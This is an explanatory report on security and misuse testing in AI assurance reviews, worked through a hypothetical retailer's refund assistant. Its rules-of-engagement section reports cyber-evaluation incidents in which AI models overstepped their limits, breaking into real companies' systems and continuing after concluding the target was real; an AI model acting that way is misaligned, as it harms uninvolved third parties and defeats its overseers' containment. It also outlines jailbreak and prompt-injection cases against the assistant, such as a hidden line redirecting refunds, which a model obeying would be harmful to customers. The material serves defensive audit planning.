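# Security and misuse testing in AI assurance reviews

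## What an AI assurance review is and what its security part covers

An AI assurance review is an evidence-based assessment of an AI system, and of the organisation that builds or runs it, for people who must decide whether to rely on the system. They may sit on a company's board, buy software for a hospital, or set premiums at an insurer. Few of them can inspect the system themselves, and the organisation that knows it best has an incentive to describe it favourably. So an independent reviewer examines the system against stated requirements and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long reviewed company accounts this way, and much of the vocabulary of AI assurance comes from them.

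A full review covers many properties, including accuracy, fairness, privacy and legal compliance. The security part covers how well the system withstands deliberate attempts to make it go wrong, whether by users who try to use it for purposes its rules forbid or by outsiders who send it inputs designed to deceive it.

A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a language model rented from another company. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to £200. The company that trained the model is its developer, and the retailer, which uses it in a service, is the deployer. Before renewing the retailer's cover, its insurer wants to know whether a dishonest customer, or a stranger with an email account, could use the assistant to steal money or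 other people's data.

### The parts of an engagement

The general standard for this kind of work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards accountants use across the world. It covers assurance on everything except historical financial information. It defines an assurance engagement as one in which a reviewer (the IAASB's word is "practitioner") aims to gather sufficient and appropriate evidence for a conclusion that raises the confidence of people other than the party under review. The table sets out the parts.

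| Part | Meaning | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever is responsible for the thing under examination | The retailer, for the assistant as it runs; the developer still answers for the model |
| Reviewer | Whoever conducts the engagement | An outside firm with assurance and security skills |
| Intended users | The people the reviewer expects to use the report | The retailer's board and its insurer |
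| Subject matter | The thing under examination | The assistant's resistance to misuse and to crafted inputs |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | For instance, that nobody can obtain a refund on another person's order |
| Evidence | The information behind the conclusion | Settings, refund logs, interviews, results of attempted attacks |
| Conclusion | The reviewer's written judgement | Whether the assistant meets the criteria, and on what basis |

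The IAASB separates the subject matter from the "subject matter information", which is the result of measuring the subject matter against the criteria. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the reviewer, usually the responsible party, does the measuring, and the reviewer judges whether the result is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the reviewer does the measuring. A retailer that has never tested its assistant has no result to attest, so its reviewer will have to do a direct engagement. If the retailer has tested the assistant, it can make a statement about the results. Omissions count as misstatements, so a claim that the assistant withstood 500 attacks is wrong if it leaves out another that succeeded.

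Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. "The assistant is secure" fails as a criterion because two competent reviewers could apply it and reach opposite answers. The IAASB calls the quantity of evidence its sufficiency and the quality of evidence its appropriateness. Repeating one well-known trick a thousand times adds a good deal of evidence but does very little to improve its quality.

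Before accepting the job, the reviewer must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If the client's restrictions look certain to prevent any conclusion, the reviewer must decline the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires acceptance. The reviewer may well have to decline if a retailer wants a security conclusion but forbids anyone to attack even a copy of the assistant.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

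Every engagement under the standard aims for either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the reviewer accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement. The IAASB's definitions don't attach a percentage to either level, but they require even limited assurance to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

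At the limited level of assurance, the reviewer identifies the areas where a material misstatement is likely and focuses the work there. At the reasonable level, the reviewer also assesses the risks of material misstatement, evaluates the design of the organisation's internal controls over how it prepared its information, and confirms that those controls exist, not just by asking staff. If the reviewer plans to rely on the controls, or cannot get enough evidence any other way, the reviewer must also test that they work in operation.

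Suppose the retailer states that its assistant paid no fraudulent refunds last quarter. The controls in question are the ones that produce this figure: who logs refunds, who decides that one was fraudulent, and what becomes of the cases nobody looked at. A reviewer giving limited assurance might ask how staff compile the figure and then sample the riskiest kind of refund. One giving reasonable assurance would follow the process from email to ledger and test it. (The £200 ceiling is another matter. It belongs to the assistant's own protections, hence to the subject matter, and a reviewer has to look at it under either level.)

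The work in a limited assurance review can grow after the client has budgeted for it. If something leads the reviewer to believe that the statement may be materially wrong, the reviewer must keep gathering evidence until the doubt is settled. A single successful trick against the refund function can be enough to require this extra work.

### Assurance, audit, evaluation and penetration test

The terms evaluation, verification and assessment are easily confused, partly because specialists use them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it, verification as confirming that a particular claim is true, and assessment as either or both. For example, sending the assistant 500 known trick messages and counting the ones that work is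 an evaluation, while checking that the payment software refuses a refund of £201 is a verification. An insurer can do little with either result until someone judges it against criteria and takes responsibility for that judgement.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission and report how far they got. The owner usually picks the targets and is often the only reader. This work closely resembles consulting and agreed-upon procedures, both of which the IAASB places outside assurance. In agreed-upon procedures, a professional carries out a list of steps and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. Most penetration tests probably belong in one of these two categories. Their findings can still serve as evidence in an assurance engagement, but the reviewer has to evaluate the testers' competence and objectivity, agree the scope of their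 work with them, and judge whether that work is adequate for the purpose. If the firm that sold the retailer its fraud filter also ran the test, the reviewer would need to examine its objectivity closely.

Researchers disagree about what "audit" means. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits from assurance. They say audits look for problems in a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines the processes behind those outcomes, covers the system's whole life cycle and aims at improvement. They consider audit one large component of assurance. Brundage and colleagues instead define an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party that provides some degree of assurance, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade that degree.

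Much of this disagreement is about terminology. The audits that Brundage and colleagues want would cover a company's governance and continue after release, which Kim and colleagues treat as part of assurance. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier writers used "audit" for much of what their paper describes. Accounting usage is closer to that of Brundage and colleagues. The full title of ISAE 3000 is "Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information", which implies that a financial audit is itself an assurance engagement.

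One difference that matters in practice is how closely the reviewer works with the client. Kim and colleagues describe assurance as continuous work with an organisation to reduce its risks, and two of the experts they interviewed stressed an ongoing partnership between reviewer and client. But their own report template includes a statement that the reviewer is independent of the client, and the IAASB makes independence a condition of accepting the work. A reviewer who helped design the retailer's refund checks probably could not later judge them independently for its insurer.

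### A whole review, and the place of security in it

Kim and colleagues' framework, which has four tools, is still a useful illustration of a complete review. They built it at Carnegie Mellon University with funding from a university centre that the accounting firm PwC sponsors.

The reviewer first identifies the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. A responsibility matrix records how involved each role was at each stage of the system's life, from the first case for building it to monitoring it in use. The reviewer uses the matrix to decide whom to question about what, and takes the questions from an interview protocol. For example, the reviewer asks leaders what would cause them to shut the system down, and deployers how they would know when to return to an earlier version. The reviewer also collects data, code, models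 and documents.

All this feeds into a maturity matrix, a grid of good practice. The last tool, the report template, lists 41 rows from the matrix. The reviewer grades each row twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. The template then turns the grades into a rating from 1 to 4 for each stage and for the whole system. A rating of 1 means that the reviewer had too little access to judge. If any row is graded Lagging, its stage can be rated no higher than 2, however good the other rows are. The whole system gets the rating of its lowest stage.

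None of the 41 rows is specifically about security, though that rule ought to suit it because attackers look for the weakest point. The word "security" appears in a note to the row on legal and ethical compliance, which deals with the use of data and its protection against breaches. Two other rows cover misuse: a team should consider who might misuse the system (the row on risks and harms) and take steps to prevent inappropriate use, with detection and penalties at the top grade (the row on use cases). None of the six rows for the testing stage requires anyone to attack the system, so a system could earn the highest rating without anyone ever having tried to trick it. Kim and colleagues do tell reviewers to check compliance with applicable regulations and standards, which reviewers must first identify and which could include security requirements.

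Sixteen of the 41 rows concern data and statistical modelling, and for the retailer's assistant, only the developer could answer most of them. Read literally, the rules would give the retailer an overall rating of 1 for lack of access, however well it managed its own part. Three of the experts raised the general problem and suggested changes for companies that use other firms' models, such as adding a separate role for "integrators" or omitting some stages. Brundage and colleagues write about developers and leave pure deployers aside, but they maintain that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

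Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it; they interviewed four employees there. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing; they interviewed seven people there. The interviews showed that the firm had built the tagging tool under pressure from managers who wanted to be seen doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. A designer called the result something "no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user had no way to get concrete information about the tool's downstream effects. Staff turnover had left gaps in what people could remember about both projects.

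They also interviewed six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit, each after a presentation of about ten minutes. Most found the framework sound and easy to learn. One thought it was too high-level, another thought it was less applicable to general-purpose AI systems, and a third could not imagine any organisation he or she had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

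This evidence is early, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Members of the research team ran both pilots and used the first to help develop the maturity matrix, so that pilot hardly counts as an independent test of it. They recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals. The most important limit for security is that they relied on interviews in the pilots and gathered no data, performance records or documentation from either system. Interviews can reveal that a team never considered misuse, but they cannot establish that a safeguard works.

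### Misuse, attack and accident

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm or break the rules set for its use. For example, a customer whose parcel arrived writes to an AI assistant that it never came, and the assistant refunds him £80. This takes no technical skill, and the same lie works on human clerks.

An adversarial input is one that somebody builds on purpose to make a model behave wrongly. If the retailer screens emails with a small model that flags suspected fraud, a claim full of deliberately odd spellings may get past it, even though a human reader would understand the text. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of adversarial input. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a customer might present a request for a stranger's delivery address as a scene in a play, and the assistant supplies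 the address. In a prompt injection, somebody places instructions in an input to make the model depart from what its operator or user intended. The input often comes from a third party. For example, an honest customer might unknowingly forward a courier's message containing a hidden line that tells the assistant to send the refund to another account.

A safeguard is a measure to prevent, detect or limit misuse or attack. The £200 ceiling on refunds is a safeguard because it limits the loss from each fraudulent refund, though it doesn't prevent fraud. Hardening means adding or strengthening safeguards so that an attack takes more effort or does less damage. If the ceiling is set only in the assistant's written instructions, one example of hardening is to move it into the payment software, so that the software rejects any larger refund regardless of the model's output.

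The retailer needs different defences against the lying customer and the attacker who wrote the courier's hidden line. It knows the customer's name and order number, and can limit his claims or close his account. The attacker has no account to close, and the person whose email carried the attack is a victim. The two cases can overlap, since anyone can write to a customer-service address. A customer who plants hidden instructions in his own email is misusing the system through prompt injection, so it helps to record who acted separately from the method used.

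Accidental failures involve no adversary. For example, the assistant might misread an order number and refund the wrong person. Such errors matter to a review, but they belong mainly to its work on accuracy because they behave differently from attacks. Suppose an error of this kind occurs in one ordinary email in 10,000 and costs the retailer £200 each time. The average loss is 2p per email. But someone who discovers which wording triggers the error can send it 500 times in a night, and the retailer loses £100,000 if nothing interrupts the run. A failure rate measured on honest customers therefore doesn't limit how much an attacker can take.

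Brundage and colleagues similarly separate intentional misuse from unintended system behaviour in their list of risks an audit should cover. Their other two categories are information security, such as the theft of a model or of user data, and social effects, such as addiction to AI. Prompt injection can span the first three. The hidden line in the courier's message is a deliberate attack, it makes the assistant behave in a way its operator never intended, and a slightly different line could have made it send out customers' data instead of money. A review that gives each category to a different team needs to decide at the start which team will test for prompt injection.

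## Setting the scope of the security review

The reviewer and the client agree in a written scope statement on what the review will examine, how deeply, and under what rules. They need this agreement before testing starts because its terms are much harder to change once results come in. For example, if a chatbot's refund function has just failed a test, the client has a reason to argue that it was never meant to be included.

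### The decision and the system boundary

The scope of a security review depends on the decision the report will inform. The retailer's insurer has to decide whether to renew the retailer's cover and at what price, so it needs a rough estimate of how much a fraudster could take in a year and how many customers' records could leak. A board deciding only whether to raise the refund ceiling from £200 to £500 could manage with a shorter review. Schellman, a firm that sells penetration tests, reports in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) that most clients, when asked about their goal, first answer that somebody wants to see a test report. Schellman suggests they ask what the worst outcome of their particular use of AI would be, and then let the testers try to simulate it.

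It also helps to agree in advance which results would change the decision. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute says it aims to define beforehand which results from its tests of advanced models would count as crossing a danger threshold. The insurer might say that it will refuse cover if a stranger with no account can obtain any refund, and charge more if a real customer can obtain two refunds on one order. The reviewer would then know to spend more time on email from strangers than on getting the assistant to swear.

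The next step is to set the boundary of the system. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit MITRE, divides a system that uses AI into four elements and requires somebody to address every risk in at least one of them. The environment is the infrastructure, network, computing and storage. The platform is the application software, the AI software and the operating system. The other two are the model and the data used to train and tune it. At the retailer, the environment includes the mail servers and cloud accounts, and the platform includes the program that passes emails to the model and carries out its requests.

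The division works well as a checklist but has one gap for a system like this. Its data element covers training and tuning, while the retailer is mainly exposed through the customers' emails, attachments and order records that the assistant reads as it works. These would have to go under storage or application software, where a reviewer could easily overlook them, so they should have their own line, as should the clerks who take over difficult cases. One practical method is to follow a single refund from the customer's email to the bank account and list every component and person that could change the result.

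### Four ways to draw the boundary wrongly

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole organisation or system that is based on only one part of it. A reviewer can mislead the reader in this way even when their findings about that part are correct. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens at companies that develop the most capable models, and each has a counterpart at the retailer.

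One scoping mistake, called portfolio blindness, is to review only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer usually also has research versions, previews for partners, versions tuned for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose the retailer's own staff use a second version of the assistant that can refund up to £1,000. If the reviewer tests only the customer version, the finding will be true, but the insurer will misjudge the possible loss. The reviewer can avoid this by asking for a list of every deployment that shares the same tools or data before choosing which to test.

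Configuration drift occurs when the running system stops matching the one under review. The model can stay the same while someone changes its written instructions, a filter's threshold, the tools it can use or the rules that send some requests to a different model. For example, the retailer might test a copy with a strict fraud filter, then relax the filter in the live system because it was blocking honest customers. Or it might send emails to a cheaper model at night. The reviewer should record the configuration at the start, compare it with the live one, and state in the scope which changes would require new testing.

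A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe. The retailer's model declines to give out a stranger's address when someone asks for it in a chat. The order-lookup tool correctly returns the details of whatever order number it receives, and the mail tool correctly sends whatever text it receives. Each passes its own test, but together they allow a hidden line in a forwarded email to trigger a lookup and send the result to an outsider. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls around a worrying model may keep the risk low. Someone therefore has to test the assembled system from end to end.

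The remaining error is to overlook weak security behind a well-protected product. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose public interface has good authentication and abuse monitoring, but whose storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. The retailer holds no weights, but it has a staff console for editing the assistant's instructions and refund settings. If a dozen people share the password to that console, spending three weeks testing the customer inbox will miss the easiest way in.

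### Assets, attackers and kinds of misuse

Once the boundary is set, the reviewer lists what is worth protecting inside it. For the retailer, that means money, customers' names, addresses and order histories, and the secret keys that let its software use the developer's model. Schellman adds the deployer's bill for using a rented model, which can grow large if nobody monitors usage. A model can also become a sensitive asset. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to confidential information, its owner must assume that the information is now part of the model and might be extracted. A retailer that tunes a model on old customer emails should therefore protect the model as carefully as the emails.

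The choice of attackers determines how hard the testers should try. A description such as "hackers" is too vague to plan around, so the scope should state each attacker's way in, skill, time, money and knowledge of the system. The AI Security Institute recommends simulating these attackers. If the concern is an inexperienced person, testers can take their prompts from recorded sessions with such people. If it is a motivated and well-resourced group, testers should put more specialised effort into drawing out what the model can do.

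Comparing what an attack costs with what it gains helps reviewers decide how much effort to assume from attackers. Suppose that finding a trick that works on the assistant takes 40 hours of skilled labour at £50 an hour, or £2,000, and that each use gains a £200 refund. Someone who can use the trick only once loses £1,800, but someone who can repeat it breaks even after ten refunds and profits from every later one. An organised group that can create many customer accounts will therefore put in far more work than a single dishonest customer, so the retailer's controls on new accounts and daily refund totals belong in the scope alongside the model. Hostile intelligence services could do all this and more, but they are unlikely to pursue refund fraud, so it is reasonable to leave them out as long as the report notes the exclusion.

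Categories of misuse come from the same exercise. Brundage and colleagues list cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale disinformation, violent crime, fraud and sexual abuse imagery among the misuse risks for leading developers. Most of these depend far more on the underlying model than on how a retailer uses it for customer service. For the retailer, the main categories are refund fraud, obtaining other people's data, and using the assistant for free as a general-purpose chatbot. The retailer might also include abusive content sent under its name. A short check of whether the assistant gives seriously dangerous help is still worthwhile, because the retailer's instructions to the model could have accidentally weakened the developer's safeguards.

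### How much access, and the four AI Assurance Levels

A reviewer with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would, and so can report only on what a customer might discover in the time available. With white-box access, the reviewer can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights. Grey-box access falls between the two. More access usually makes testing more efficient, since a reviewer who has read the fraud filter's rules doesn't have to spend days guessing them. Clients resist giving more access because it exposes trade secrets and customers' data.

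The table condenses Brundage and colleagues' account of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions, black-box, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
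| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable; safety cases, incident records, staff from several functions | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; basic control failures | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or several colluding parties |
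| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet |

Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1 they accept the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 they gather most of the evidence directly, but assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 should be reliable even if the company devotes large resources to cheating. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

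In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and said that early pilots had taken place. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible at the time, but that these levels might be possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

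Because the scheme is meant for developers, only part of it suits a retailer. A retailer has no training runs to hide, so the checks on computing hardware and training data do not apply, and the cost figures probably don't either. But a retailer's reviewer can still follow the scheme's practice of listing, next to each conclusion, what the review could not have detected and what the reviewer took on trust.

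The levels fit a deployer badly because the access it can give is uneven. The retailer can give a reviewer everything it owns, including prompts, filter settings and refund logs, and arrange interviews, perhaps within a week. But it can't switch off the developer's own filters or supply several versions of the model from before and after safety training, which is typical access even at AAL-1. A reviewer of the assistant would do better to describe access to the retailer's material and to the developer's model separately than to claim a level. AAL-1's name, "limited assurance", can also cause confusion because it is one of the IAASB's two levels. A report that uses the phrase should specify which scale it comes from.

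Brundage and colleagues also want access to include the freedom to choose methods, widen the inquiry when something turns up, and test in an environment where the company can't watch or influence the auditors. The company should also promise not to train on the test inputs without consent, they say. If a client refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For instance, a retailer that withholds its refund logs shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt on how many refunds were fraudulent.

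### Relying on a model that the deployer cannot inspect

Kressel and colleagues write that most organisations will acquire large language models with little or no way to determine the risks of running them. How much this matters depends on how the organisation obtains and runs the model. Schellman says that if the deployer rents a model through a provider's interface, the provider secures the interface and its external network, while the deployer still has to protect its keys, handle the model's output safely and keep logs. A deployer that runs an openly available model itself also has to protect the model from unauthorised access. If the deployer has trained or tuned a model, testers should examine the training data, possible leaks from it and the model's resistance to targeted attacks.

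When a company rents a model, as the retailer does, the reviewer can rely on the developer's documents for facts that the company's own setup doesn't alter, such as which model version it receives, how long the developer keeps customers' emails, how the developer guards its own servers, and whether it has tested the model for help with weapons. The report should attribute each of these facts to the developer. Before accepting a test result, the reviewer should check that it concerns the version the retailer uses, with the same safeguards switched on, and find out who ran the test, when, and with how much effort. The documents often omit these details. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting on outside tests was sparse and inconsistent at the end of 2025, and that some companies omitted the evaluators' names.

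Anything that depends on the retailer's instructions, tools or data needs testing again. Suppose the developer reports that its model resisted nearly all the hidden instructions in a set of test documents, but none of those documents was a courier's message and the model had no refund tool to misuse. The reviewer can then expect some resistance, and can perhaps spend less time on the crudest attacks, but can conclude little more. Refusal of harmful requests also needs retesting, and a small sample can show whether the retailer's configuration has broken the developer's safeguards.

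Risks that the retailer's reviewer can neither test nor reasonably accept on someone's word belong among the exclusions. These include theft of the model from the developer, tampering with its training data, and abuse by the developer's staff. Brundage and colleagues would want deployers to be able to point to an audit of the underlying model, but few currently could, because outside assessment of developers is voluntary and concentrated among a few companies. The reviewer can still reach a conclusion about the assistant if they state plainly that it assumes the developer's statements are correct.

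### Exclusions and the time allowed

Every review leaves things out, and how a reader should interpret an omission depends on the reason for it. Brundage and colleagues give three examples: limited resources, a risk that doesn't apply, and denial of access. An insurer can accept "We did not test telephone calls because the assistant does not answer them" without further thought, but needs to think more about "We did not test attachments because the retailer would not allow it."

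A good way to test a proposed exclusion is to imagine that the excluded part fails completely and ask whether the insurer would then decide differently. If attackers could use attachments to reach the refund function, the insurer surely would. In that case, the parties should bring attachments into scope, or the reviewer should state the exclusion prominently next to the conclusion. Otherwise, a narrow scope can let an organisation keep its commitments in form only, as Brundage and colleagues warn. The client may not be free to choose some exclusions, since the law can require an audit to cover particular matters.

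The AI Security Institute's arrangement for testing under tight deadlines is useful for deciding how long to allow. It describes three tiers:

- Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard testing adds manual work, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming, and takes one to two weeks.
- Elevated testing includes full red-teaming by experts and can take several weeks.

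A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to testing at the next. The Institute calls the scheme a work in progress and says nobody yet knows how often a light test gives a clean result where a deeper one would find a problem. A clean result from a light test is therefore a poor reason to stop testing when the decision is important.

The number of tester-days matters as much as the dates. Three people working for two weeks provide 30 tester-days, while a fraud ring that has found a promising trick can keep going for months. The report should give the number of tester-days so that readers can compare it with the time available to the attackers in the scope. It's also sensible to reserve some days for the extra work that a successful attack can require. The Institute considered the science too immature for independent tests to certify that a system is safe, and a longer timetable would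 not have changed that.

### Rules of engagement

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, but a modern service usually has several owners. A retailer, for example, can permit attacks on its own software but not on the systems of its hosting company, payment firm, courier or AI model developer. The reviewer needs written consent from each company whose systems the attacks would reach, or a test copy of the service that isn't connected to those systems. The consent should name the systems, dates and methods covered, and a person on each side who can stop the work at any hour.

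A security test can affect people who never agreed to it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice computer to retrieve hidden information. An outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

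In one challenge, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, a model that had difficulty reaching the practice target attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another challenge, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used to gain further access. In the remaining case, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. The model that attacked the company with the shared name also concluded in its reasoning that its target was real, but it continued the attack.

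Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says the firm normally checks that an invented company doesn't overlap with a real one, but this domain was little known and the check missed it. Irregular stresses that the instructions gave the addresses where the model should find the practice target. Anthropic says its prompt placed no limits on where to look. Both statements can be true, because telling a model where the target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

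Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of missing all six. Irregular says the incidents usually happened late in a simulation, often hundreds of steps in, and that ordinary monitoring tools are a poor fit because they flag the attacks that the test is supposed to include. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until late July, and neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything.

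Other developers had used the same environments. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability at another company. Willison (2026) quotes news coverage in which a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had given the model internet access. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environment in a separate incident with OpenAI's models. One supplier's mistake could thus affect several clients, none of whom had checked the network themselves. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked who had authorised the test with reduced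 safeguards. A scope statement should name the person who authorises such a test.

Accounts differ somewhat on how far the models were at fault. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. In August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The August post also mentions a case at the AI Security Institute in which a model took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. The safest reading for a reviewer is that containment has to work even when the model ignores its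 instructions, and that a developer's favourable pre-release assessment is no substitute for containment.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which also make good general rules:

- Run the test in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Try to break out of the environment first, under close supervision and without internet access.
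- Make sure the task has a solution, because models that can't reach their target tend to look elsewhere.
- State the permitted targets and actions as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a claim about the environment may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the run live, and end it when the model leaves the agreed scope.

These practices don't apply to customers who use Anthropic's ordinary, safeguarded models, so a review of a shop's assistant could legitimately do less. But the reasons behind them still hold, because the testers will be trying to make the assistant send emails and money to the wrong people, and some may use an AI agent to generate the attacks. The retailer should therefore provide a copy of the system with invented customers, a payment simulator and a mail server that delivers only to addresses the testers control. A copy is less realistic than the live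 system. Irregular makes a similar point about cyber tests, saying that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. A few harmless checks on the live system, with refunds going to an account the retailer owns, can confirm that the copy behaves like the original.

Stop conditions should be specific enough that testers don't have to interpret them. Testing should stop if a real customer's data appears, if any message or payment leaves the test systems, or if an automated attacker contacts an address that isn't on the list. Software outside the model should enforce as many of these conditions as possible. Anthropic built a monitor for its own tests that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The rules should also set a deadline for telling anyone affected. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and notified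 the victims it could reach on 27 July, which is a long wait for a company whose credentials have been stolen.

Successful tests produce dangerous material, such as messages that reliably trick the assistant, working passwords or personal data. The parties should agree who may see it, where the reviewer stores it and when they delete it. Irregular recommends arranging in advance how to share evidence such as transcripts, after having to work this out during an incident. The retailer's engineers need the exact wording of a successful attack to fix the weakness, but the insurer needs only the kind of attack, the effort it took and how often it worked. To check whether the assistant will help with something gravely dangerous, testers can use harmless stand-in questions and stop at the first sign of compliance, without collecting the full answer.

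### A scope statement for the retail assistant

The statement below assumes a review for the insurer with three weeks of testing. All its details are hypothetical.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the insurer renews the retailer's fraud and data-loss cover for 12 months, and at what price |
| System | The customer assistant (refunds up to £200) and the staff version (up to £1,000), in the configuration that the reviewer records on day one |
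| Inside the boundary | Incoming email and attachments, fraud filter, written instructions, order lookup, refund software, outgoing email, staff console, clerks who handle difficult cases |
| Assets | Refund money; customers' personal data; keys to the model and payment services; the monthly bill for the model |
| Attackers | A dishonest customer with a few hours; a stranger with an email account; a fraud ring with skilled members, many accounts and several weeks; an employee with console access |
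| Misuse | Refund fraud, disclosure of other people's data, free use as a general chatbot, abusive content; a brief check for dangerous help |
| Access | Full access to the retailer's settings, logs and relevant staff; black-box access to the rented model |
| Taken from the developer | Model version, data retention, security of its servers, tests for help with weapons. The reviewer attributes these to the developer and does not verify them |
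| Excluded: outside the retailer's control | Theft of the model, tampering with its training, abuse by the developer's staff. The retailer has no means of granting access |
| Excluded: by choice | Attacks by intelligence services (unlikely for refund fraud); physical break-ins (a separate review covers them); accidental errors (the accuracy review covers them) |
| Time | Three testers for 15 working days each, 45 tester-days in all; 10 more in reserve if an attack on refunds succeeds |
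| Permission | Written consent from the retailer, its cloud host and the developer; the payment firm's systems stay out of reach behind a simulator |
| Test conditions | An isolated copy with invented customers; the reviewer checks the isolation every morning; five live checks with the retailer's own account |
| Stop conditions | Real customer data appears, a message or payment leaves the test systems, or automated tools contact an unlisted address. Either side can stop the work at any time |
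| Dangerous outputs | Encrypted storage; access for the testers and two named engineers; deletion after 90 days; the insurer receives kinds of attack, effort and success rates |
| Incidents | The reviewer tells the retailer within one hour, and the two notify any affected outsider within 24 hours |
| Changes | The reviewer may widen the tests inside the boundary. Any new exclusion needs a written reason, which appears in the report |

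## Choosing the standards to judge against

Once the scope statement has set what the reviewer will examine, the parties need criteria for how good it has to be. They should agree these before testing too, because a retailer that has seen the results will prefer criteria it has already met. Most published standards cover what an organisation should do about AI security but not how well its system must then resist attack, so the reviewer usually has to write that part.

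### What makes a criterion usable

The IAASB's qualities for suitable criteria include relevance and completeness. "The assistant never swears" is simple to check, but it isn't relevant to an insurer that covers fraud. "No tester obtains a fraudulent refund" is relevant but incomplete, because an assistant that refused every refund would satisfy it. A second criterion is needed to cover how the assistant handles honest claims.

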